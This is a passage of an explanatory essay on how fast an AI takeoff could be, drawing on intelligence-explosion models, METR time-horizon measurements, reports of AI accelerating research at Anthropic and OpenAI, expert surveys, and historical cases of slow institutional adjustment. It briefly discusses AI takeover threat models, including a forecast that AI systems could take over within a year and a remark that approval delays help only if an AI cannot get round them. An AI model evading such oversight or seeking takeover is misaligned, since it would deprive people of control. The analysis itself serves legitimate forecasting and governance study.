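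How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps useful research, however many researchers there are. For example, if labour and experiments matter equally and the elasticity is one half, an unlimited supply of researchers can at most double the output. Below 1, software alone could cause an explosion only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could also cause one. Above 1, an explosion is possible but not guaranteed.

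Estimates of the elasticity fall on both sides of 1. Chan and colleagues say the limited evidence suggests that software alone couldn't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has shown that they do. Researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, and millions of automated researchers might get better at it. They might also concentrate on ideas that need little testing. With plenty of time to think, an AI could spend the equivalent of a year working out which experiment was worth running, while a person with plenty of chips and little time would just run one to see what happens.

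More computing power would also loosen the constraint, but more slowly. Better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data, which adds an economic feedback loop to the one in software. Local politics can interrupt the economic loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

Some of the delay comes from training, which can take three months or more for a leading model, and an AI can't learn from its successor until the successor exists. Ord calls the time one round of the loop takes the generation time. In the standard equation, if each doubling takes less time than the last, growth reaches infinity on a definite date. At *r* = 1.2, with a first doubling of four months, that happens in month 37. Ord doubts that anybody in the field takes such dates literally. He shows that growth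 can't follow this path unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, and that some kinds of growth are faster than exponential but never reach infinity.

A minimum generation time could matter more than *r*. If no doubling in the example could take less than three months, the ten doublings would take 31 months at *r* = 2 and just under 32 at *r* = 1.2, so the difference between an almost hard takeoff and a semi-hard one would almost disappear. A takeoff could still be faster if each new model were several doublings better than the last, or if developers kept improving a finished model instead of training a new one, though nobody has good data on how much they could improve it.

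Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues take the possibility more seriously, but agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. Even a temporary explosion could leave AI far ahead of people. If *r* stayed at 2 for only five doublings, software would be 32 times as good within a year.

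### Physical tests

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* uses a simulation to support its argument about slow physical experiments. The simulated agents search for improvements by testing hypotheses one after another and keeping the ones that work. Some discoveries open up further hypotheses, as in a technology tree.

An agent's intelligence is a number, *b*, between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability *b*, and otherwise picks one at random. A regular agent has *b* = 0.1 and a superintelligent one has *b* = 0.9. Intelligence affects only which hypothesis the agent tests, not how long the test takes. If a share *p* of the hypotheses would lead to progress, an agent picks a useful one with probability *b* + (1 − *b*)*p*.

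Suppose one hypothesis in ten is useful. The superintelligent agent picks a useful one 91% of the time and the regular agent 19% of the time, so the superintelligent agent is about 4.8 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, the advantage rises towards a limit of nine (0.9 ÷ 0.1). When most hypotheses are useful, a random guess usually works and the advantage nearly vanishes.

The simulation has six scenarios with 100 dimensions of possible improvement, and it runs each of five intelligence levels 100 times. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. The superintelligent agent finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as the regular one. An agent that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time in the digital world and 902 in the physical one. If a unit were a day, that would be nine days compared with two and a half years.

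The 95-fold gap between those times mostly reflects the assumption that physical tests take 100 times as long, and the ninefold limit follows from how the paper defines intelligence. A real superintelligence might design one experiment that answered fifty questions, or replace a slow test with a quick one, but the simulation includes neither possibility. It also compares agents at fixed levels of intelligence, so it can't show what happens when an agent keeps improving itself. The simulation makes the paper's argument precise but doesn't give much independent evidence for it.

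The paper discusses several replies: automated laboratories could shorten each round of experiments, existing knowledge might already be enough for an AI's goals, or the AI might reason its way to the answer from existing data. The paper responds with the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but detected only in 2012. This shows that confirmation can be slow, but an AI doesn't always need to be certain. An engineer who is 90% sure of a design can test it by building it, and the result may also be the finished product.

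Physical tests would do little to delay AI research, because most of its experiments run on computers, but governments can add delays. When the simulation made ten of the steps wait for authorisation, the superintelligent agent's advantage in the digital world fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. The drop is partly arithmetic, since if one agent needs 10 days and another needs 90, making both wait 50 more days reduces the faster one's advantage from ninefold to about 2.3-fold. An approval process that hardly inconveniences a slow developer could therefore take up most of a superintelligent one's time, provided the AI can't get round it.

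Physical delays can hold up a defence more than the threat, so they don't always help people to adapt. Chan and colleagues give the example of an AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus copies itself and spreads on its own, but somebody has to manufacture the vaccine, deliver it and inject it into one person at a time.

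## Measured AI progress, adoption and expert surveys

A takeoff begins at AGI, which today's systems haven't clearly reached, so nobody can time one yet. But people can measure how fast AI is approaching AGI and estimate how long a takeoff would last at the same pace. The estimate depends heavily on whether they measure AI's performance on tests or in the workplace.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

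The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers time people on software tasks and have AI agents attempt the same ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. Each model tries each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success, *p*, to the logarithm of the time people need. One way to write such a curve is

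*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 1, the model completes 80% of three-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. So a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a company could leave the model alone for 12 hours and rely on the result.

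In METR's long series, which starts in 2019, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, while later readings give a doubling time of about four months. A forum post also called *METR Time Horizons* describes the change as a rise from threefold growth a year before 2024 to about tenfold. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

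The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimates that GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes in March 2023, o1 had 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon therefore doubled about every six months between the first two models and about every three and a half months between the last two.

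The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Even if the horizon doubles every four months, that range spans about fifteen months of progress. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection. METR later warned that those tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The recent speed-up is probably still real, because the doubling time since o1 would be under five months even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was only 5 hours.

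Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people affect the trend less than they affect individual horizons. If METR had underestimated the length of every task by half, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary programmer, and recent progress would look slower than it was.

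Multiplying the horizon by ten is also harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Most of the growth between GPT-4 and o1 was within the easier range and the growth since then has been above it, so the later speed-up is more impressive than it looks from the doubling times alone.

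In November 2026 METR updated its time horizon plot, using much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update as evidence about AI's usefulness for AI research, and its full title adds that AI's abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgment about which research direction to choose is hard to train because no computer can check whether the choice was worthwhile.

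The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar pace. Epoch AI estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. The technology writer Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to a doubling of the horizon at 80% success. If so, 15 points a year means a doubling every four months. This suggests that the faster trend isn't peculiar to METR's tasks, though it isn't independent confirmation, because the rule was derived from models that METR had already tested.

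### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies know more about their own progress than anyone else does, and some of that information is public. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because Claude writes much of the code and lines of code measure only quantity. By another of Anthropic's measures, which relies on ratings by its own models, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

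Neither figure measures how much faster the models are improving. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. Its estimates rose during the autumn to at least 1.5 times the earlier pace when it released Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated the acceleration of AI R&D inside Anthropic. Its researchers saw data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the acceleration was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth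 in training compute hadn't caused it, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

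The main finding also has weaknesses. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. That fits Naam's objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR itself acknowledges that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

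Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgment about evidence that METR says has several plausible interpretations.

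Even if AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, that doesn't show the feedback loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic has also been adding staff and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a company's ability to automate research from its decision to do so, since it might keep employing people after AI could match them at the same cost. In October, Anthropic's staff still did most of the research with AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

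The effect on the time available could still be large. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so going from a 12-hour horizon to a one-year horizon takes 7.4 doublings.

| Assumed doubling time | Basis | Time from a 12-hour to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's series since 2019 | 52 months |
| 4 months | Later readings | 30 months |
| 2.1 months | The four-month trend, accelerated 1.9-fold | 16 months |

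Each of these paces looks semi-hard. Progress would have to slow a lot to match a soft takeoff, perhaps because computing power ran short. It would have to speed up well beyond anything METR has measured to match a hard one. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and wasn't confident.

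The table also covers only one of the abilities that AGI would need. An AI that completes half of all year-long software projects could still be a programmer of ordinary talent.

### How AI performs at real research

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, which real work often isn't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update on the company's own use of AI, gives success rates for agents working unaided on its researchers' tasks. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

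Naam estimates that agents inside OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he allows for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Google's figure is about nine minutes. Projections from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave a three- or fourfold difference. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

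OpenAI's success rates suggest how both sides could be right. If tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours respectively, roughly the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, fitting the curve above gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend. But *β* fell from 1 to 0.66, so the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. At that rate it would take a year and a half to double.

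Two success rates are very little data for fitting a curve, and 80% lies well outside the range they cover. Still, it is plausible that agents can get much better at finishing long tasks some of the time without becoming much more dependable on short ones. A researcher who can easily check an agent's work may accept one that fails half the time because she can run it again, but a benefits office can't keep rerunning its decisions until one turns out to be right. Laboratories could therefore speed up well before AI is reliable enough for most institutions.

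This also helps explain why people looking at the same month's evidence disagreed about *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of a rapid intelligence explosion from Kokotajlo's forecasting group. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), the blogger Zvi compared the scenario with METR's estimate of how much research had sped up, and concluded that reality was several months ahead. Naam compared it with the length of real tasks that agents complete reliably, and concluded that the scenario overestimated this length by a factor of more than 100. Zvi's comparison is more relevant to predicting when AI could take over AI research, but few people can inspect its evidence. Naam's is a better guide to what work an employer could hand over to AI today.

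### How quickly people adopt AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that adoption matters more than either comparison. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, about as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption and diffusion, when people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in methods won't necessarily cause a sudden change in society.

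Electric motors illustrate the last stage. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric one. The large gains came when they rearranged the factory around the production process and retrained the workers, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety to slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, an American medical software company. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

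About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Figures for businesses depend on the question asked. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have recently used AI to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to just under 10% two years later, doubling about every year and a half. When the Bureau then asked about AI in any business function, the share was around 18%. In either version, a firm counts as a user even if its only use of AI is one employee drafting letters with a chatbot.

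Measured by adoption, AI is arriving at the pace of a soft takeoff. If adoption alone determined how much people had to adapt, governments would have time to watch early users, write rules and revise them. Some of the reorganizing that slows adoption is itself adaptation, as when a hospital works out who must check an AI's diagnosis.

But the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are much shorter inside companies that use AI to improve AI, because these companies don't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt it. Such a laboratory is a small organisation of enthusiasts who work mostly on computers. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that researchers could test experimental tools in one day instead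 of several, though OpenAI's own measures of activity don't prove that science is going faster.

The public may not see the results for months. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind much of the acceleration METR found finished training between July and October, but Anthropic hadn't released them. Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

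Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more open-ended tests in November and wasn't surprised that models did badly on them. His view could still hold after a large acceleration in the laboratories if the acceleration were confined to tasks with checkable answers. It would be hard to defend if a laboratory built something that could act on the world before customers adopted it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

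### What experts expected

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts how long it would take to get from human-level AI to something far better. They published the results in 2014 as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied, including 29 of the 100 most cited authors in AI. Respondents imagined that a machine existed that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then estimated the probability that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty.

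AI Impacts asked a similar question in its surveys of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022. The question's starting point was more demanding because machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its end point was AI "vastly better than humans at all professions".

| Survey | Median probability within 2 years | Within 30 years |
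|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all respondents | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most cited authors | 5% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 10% | 60% |

The typical respondent thus considered a takeoff of under two years unlikely, but the surveys provide almost no information about whether takeoff would be semi-hard or soft. In the first row, about 65% of the probability falls between two and thirty years, a range that includes both a three-year takeoff and a twenty-five-year one. Another 25% covers everything slower, including the possibility that AI never reaches that level.

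In 2016 AI Impacts also asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% put the chances at about even, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

Answers to such surveys depend heavily on the wording. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the survey a year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both cases, although Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. One version asked about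 tasks and the other about occupations, which consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been close together. Asking for a year instead of a probability can move the answer by another ten to fifteen years.

Neither expertise in AI nor a record of good forecasts on other subjects guarantees good forecasts about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of forecasting world events. The specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason not to treat either group's median forecast as a safe assumption, though one miss doesn't prove that either group is always too cautious.

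Closer observers have misjudged the pace too. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 15% to 30% in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Some forecasters then changed their views sharply. Zvi recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who popularised the idea of a slow takeoff, predicted in November 2026 that very rapid progress could allow AI systems to take over within six to twelve months. Christiano's change of mind deserves attention because he knows the arguments for a slow takeoff better than almost anyone, but Zvi warns that others may be overreacting to one report.

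Surveys are most useful for showing how far opinion has moved and how divided it is. They can't show how long a takeoff will last, because nobody can check a forecast about the years after AGI until AGI exists. They also go out of date quickly. The AI Impacts survey with the 2047 median was still the most recent large one in early 2026, but its respondents had answered in autumn 2023, when the best model METR had tested could handle tasks of about four minutes.

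## Historical studies of how fast institutions adjust

Whether people could adapt to a takeoff of a given length also depends on how fast their institutions change, which sociologists, lawyers and economists have studied for about a century. Most of the delays they measured lasted decades, though governments have occasionally acted within weeks.

### Cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in material conditions, such as the spread of factories, and the matching change in laws, customs and beliefs. His main example was compensation for workplace accidents. When people used hand tools, accidents were rare, and an injured worker could sue whoever had been careless. Factories and railways made accidents common, but American workers still had to sue. In one New York study of 902 injured workers, 397 received nothing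 and another 304 got back less than half of what the accident had cost them.

Workers' compensation laws, which pay out almost automatically, suited the new conditions much better. Ogburn judged that American industry needed them by sometime between 1850 and 1870 and that the country had largely adopted them by about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century. He estimated 300,000 deaths among male industrial workers in the forty years from 1870 by applying the accident rate of the 1910s to the whole period. Earlier laws would have prevented only some of these deaths, by giving employers a reason to make work safer.

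Nearly all of the delay came before the first lasting laws. Five states had such a law in force at the start of 1912, and 42 of the 48 had one by 1921. Germany had passed its law in the 1880s and Britain in the 1890s, so the technology alone didn't determine how long the delay was.

According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of cultural lag, critics attacked the idea as subjective, but it stayed popular because it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure something. The criticism applies to Ogburn's starting date, which depends on his view that industry should pay for accidents. Many employers in 1870 would have disputed that view. In his 1924 review, *Social Change*, Floyd Allport admired Ogburn's account of lag but noted that Ogburn treated culture as separate from human action.

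Ogburn's own example shows that a long lag may persist because somebody benefits from it, in which case slower technology wouldn't necessarily help. By 1841, when the United States had only a few thousand miles of railway, judges had begun to accept a new defence, under which an employer owed an injured worker nothing if a fellow worker had caused the accident. The law had adapted to industry quite quickly, but in the employers' favour.

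### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that would remain even if everybody had the same interests. *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) quotes him on the early stage of a technology: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people know what harm the technology will do, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

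Cars were one of his cases. A city could have restricted them easily in 1900, but few people could have foreseen smog. By the time scientists understood smog, millions lived in suburbs that they couldn't leave without a car.

Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct, rather than having governments control technologies before they spread. He was wary of projects with long lead times, very large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations and the space shuttle. A country can replace the ten worst of a hundred small power plants much more easily than it can replace one of three enormous ones. He also thought competition made correction harder, because rivals concentrate on improving the same design instead of exploring alternatives.

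AI does well on some of these criteria and badly on others. A company can withdraw a model in a day, but a data centre costs billions and takes years to build, and the leading laboratories are all competing with much the same approach.

Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge never says how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain real influence over it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that Collingridge's dilemma is less serious than it sounds. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways, so regulators can predict the harm from a new engine's exhaust without understanding how the engine works. Regulators usually act late, for example after millions of polluting cars are on the road, but they often catch up. Tighter controls cut the estimated annual deaths from American coal power from 23,600 in 2004 to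 13,200 in 2010.

The article also counts civil aviation and nuclear power as successes, because a fairly small number of expert organisations run them and build in several layers of protection. But it accepts that catching up works only if the damage done in the meantime can be undone. It also lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, which is a fair description of AI.

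### The pacing problem

Lawyers call the mismatch between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) quotes the writer Larry Downes, who said that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) includes the complaint that regulations often describe an outdated version of a technology.

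The usual example of a law falling behind technology is the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. Stanford CIS (2010), a centre for internet law, describes the Act as a model of smart lawmaking when Congress passed it, because it updated the wiretapping rules for mobile phones. But Greenemeier reports in *6-Month-Old E-Mails Easy Pickings for Police* that the Act treats an email stored on a server for more than 180 days as abandoned and therefore open to search. That was reasonable when storage was expensive and people downloaded their messages, but it made little sense once they kept years of correspondence online.

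In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant for old emails, but the bill died in the Senate. Brookings' *It’s time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) says that parts of the Act are decades out of date and that bipartisan improvements are ready. Congress has known about the problem for years, so its slowness has little to do with how fast email developed.

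Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, complains that people have said for decades that law can't keep up with technology, largely without checking whether it's true. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that hasty legislation is the larger danger, because legislators who rush to govern something new may give up the durability and generality of older law.

The email rule supports this. Its most specific provision aged worst, whereas the Fourth Amendment's general ban on unreasonable searches, ratified in 1791, still worked when a federal appeals court applied it to email in 2010. But a court can apply a general rule only after somebody brings a case, and cases are slow. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, who feared it could destroy the Earth, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it. The court refused to delay the experiment and said deciding the merits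 could take several years. The fear was groundless, but a court that slow couldn't do much about a real danger that developed in months.

### Factories, motors and wages

The economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Wages began to catch up only after 1840, rising 123% over the next sixty years while output per worker rose 90%.

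Allen attributes the delay mainly to a shortage of capital, since the new machinery required heavy investment, funded largely from profits. He also uses a pessimistic wage series, and another economic historian, Gregory Clark, thinks workers gained earlier. So the wage gap isn't a reliable measure of how slowly institutions adjusted.

Factory law is a better example. In 1802 Parliament limited the working hours of apprentices in cotton mills, but it left enforcement to local magistrates and clergymen, and little changed. A law of 1819 had the same weakness. Parliament did not create professional inspectors until 1833, and it appointed just four for about 3,000 textile mills. It therefore took 31 years to get from its first law on the problem to an enforceable one.

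Narayanan and Kapoor use factory owners' slow reorganisation around electric motors as a precedent for AI. The economic historian Paul David estimated that in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about another twenty years to reach half.

To rearrange a factory, an owner had to give each machine its own electric motor instead of driving them all by belts from one shaft. This often required a new building, so owners whose old buildings were still sound tended to wait, and expanding industries electrified first. David linked the spread of these separate motors to about half of the increase in manufacturing productivity growth during the 1920s.

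Many companies may now be at a similar stage with AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. An insurer that has to rewrite its procedures could still move faster than a mill owner, because it doesn't have to wait for a building to wear out.

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The average lag was more than a century for steam and motor ships but less than ten years for the internet. This suggests that AI will spread faster than the older technologies did.

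In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries now start using new technologies sooner than they used to, but fall further behind rich ones in how much they use them. A shorter adoption lag leaves regulators less time to act before a technology affects many people. If Parliament had taken 31 years to create inspectors for a technology that spread in ten, most of the harm would have come before the first inspection.

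### The China shock

The experience of American towns that lost factories to Chinese competition suggests that many people don't adapt faster when they have to. Imports from China rose quickly around the time it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and their colleagues estimated that the increase eliminated 2 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. That was a small share of the country's roughly 130 million jobs, but the losses were concentrated in places that made goods such as furniture and clothing.

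Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the shock stopped growing around 2010, but in 2019 the towns it hit hardest still had lower employment rates and incomes than they would have had without it. Many economists had expected the workers to move to another town or industry. Autor and his colleagues later followed individual workers and found that the total number of jobs in these towns had recovered, mostly because young people and immigrants took work in hospitals, schools and shops. Few of the former factory workers moved into those jobs, so the towns adapted largely through a new generation of workers.

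This fits the claim that adjustment costs rise with speed. Economic models often assume that each year's cost is proportional to the square of that year's change. If eliminating 1% of jobs in a year costs 1 unit, eliminating 10% costs 100 units in one year but 10 units if spread evenly over ten years. Economists use the square partly because it makes the mathematics easy, so the exact ratio means little.

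Retirement is a more concrete reason to believe the claim. If careers last forty years, about 2.5% of an occupation's original workers retire each year. Employers could halve the workforce over twenty years by not replacing them, without dismissing anyone. If they halved it over three years, only 7.5% of the original workers would have retired, and another 42.5% would have to find other work.

The China shock doesn't isolate the effect of speed, however, because the losses were also concentrated in a few places, and a slower decline might have damaged those towns too. Some costs are much the same at any speed. A hospital that replaces its records system pays for the new one whether it switches over a weekend or over a year, and during a long changeover it has to run both systems.

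### The EU AI Act

| Date | Event | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament votes to add rules for foundation models | 26 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and the member states reach a deal | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
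| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring begin, postponed from August 2026 | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products begin, postponed from August 2027 | 87 |

The Commission's proposal mainly classified AI systems by their intended purpose. A system that sorted job applications was high-risk, for example, while a spam filter was not. ChatGPT had no single purpose, since the same model could write a poem or rank job applicants. Legislators therefore added duties for general-purpose models, and stricter duties for those that pose systemic risks. The Act presumes such risks in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

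These additions took effect 32 months after the release of ChatGPT, which prompted them, a much shorter delay than for the high-risk rules. Legislators could attach the additions to a bill they were already negotiating, and the additions apply to relatively few companies. The high-risk rules apply to many more companies and rely on detailed technical standards and on authorities in 27 countries. The standards were late and some countries hadn't appointed their authorities, so in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties.

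The 39 months from proposal to entry into force therefore greatly understate the response time for high-risk AI. The first duties for high-risk systems will apply 79 months after the proposal, by which time an ability that doubles every seven months would have grown about 2,500-fold, compared with 48-fold after 39 months. The response also began before the proposal, since the Commission published a white paper on regulating AI in February 2020.

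The Act had some effect sooner, since bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025 and companies can prepare for duties before they become binding. The postponement may also have spared companies from following rules that nobody could yet interpret. Still, if a three-year takeoff had begun on the day of the proposal, it would have ended before any part of the Act was in force.

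### How governments have acted quickly

| Emergency | Fast response | Earlier preparation | What took longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | The United States stopped making civilian cars two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor | Conscription and large aircraft orders in 1940 | Ford's Willow Run plant needed about three years to reach one bomber an hour |
| 2008 financial crisis | Congress authorised $700 billion 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed | Treasury officials had drafted a bank rescue plan in April | British banks had until 2019 to separate everyday banking from riskier business |
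| Covid-19 | Britain authorised a vaccine less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome | Years of research on coronaviruses and mRNA vaccines | At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose |

In each case, people had done much of the work before the emergency. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, but they were already expanding when Japan attacked. Vaccine researchers had learned from earlier coronaviruses which protein to target and how to keep it in the right shape.

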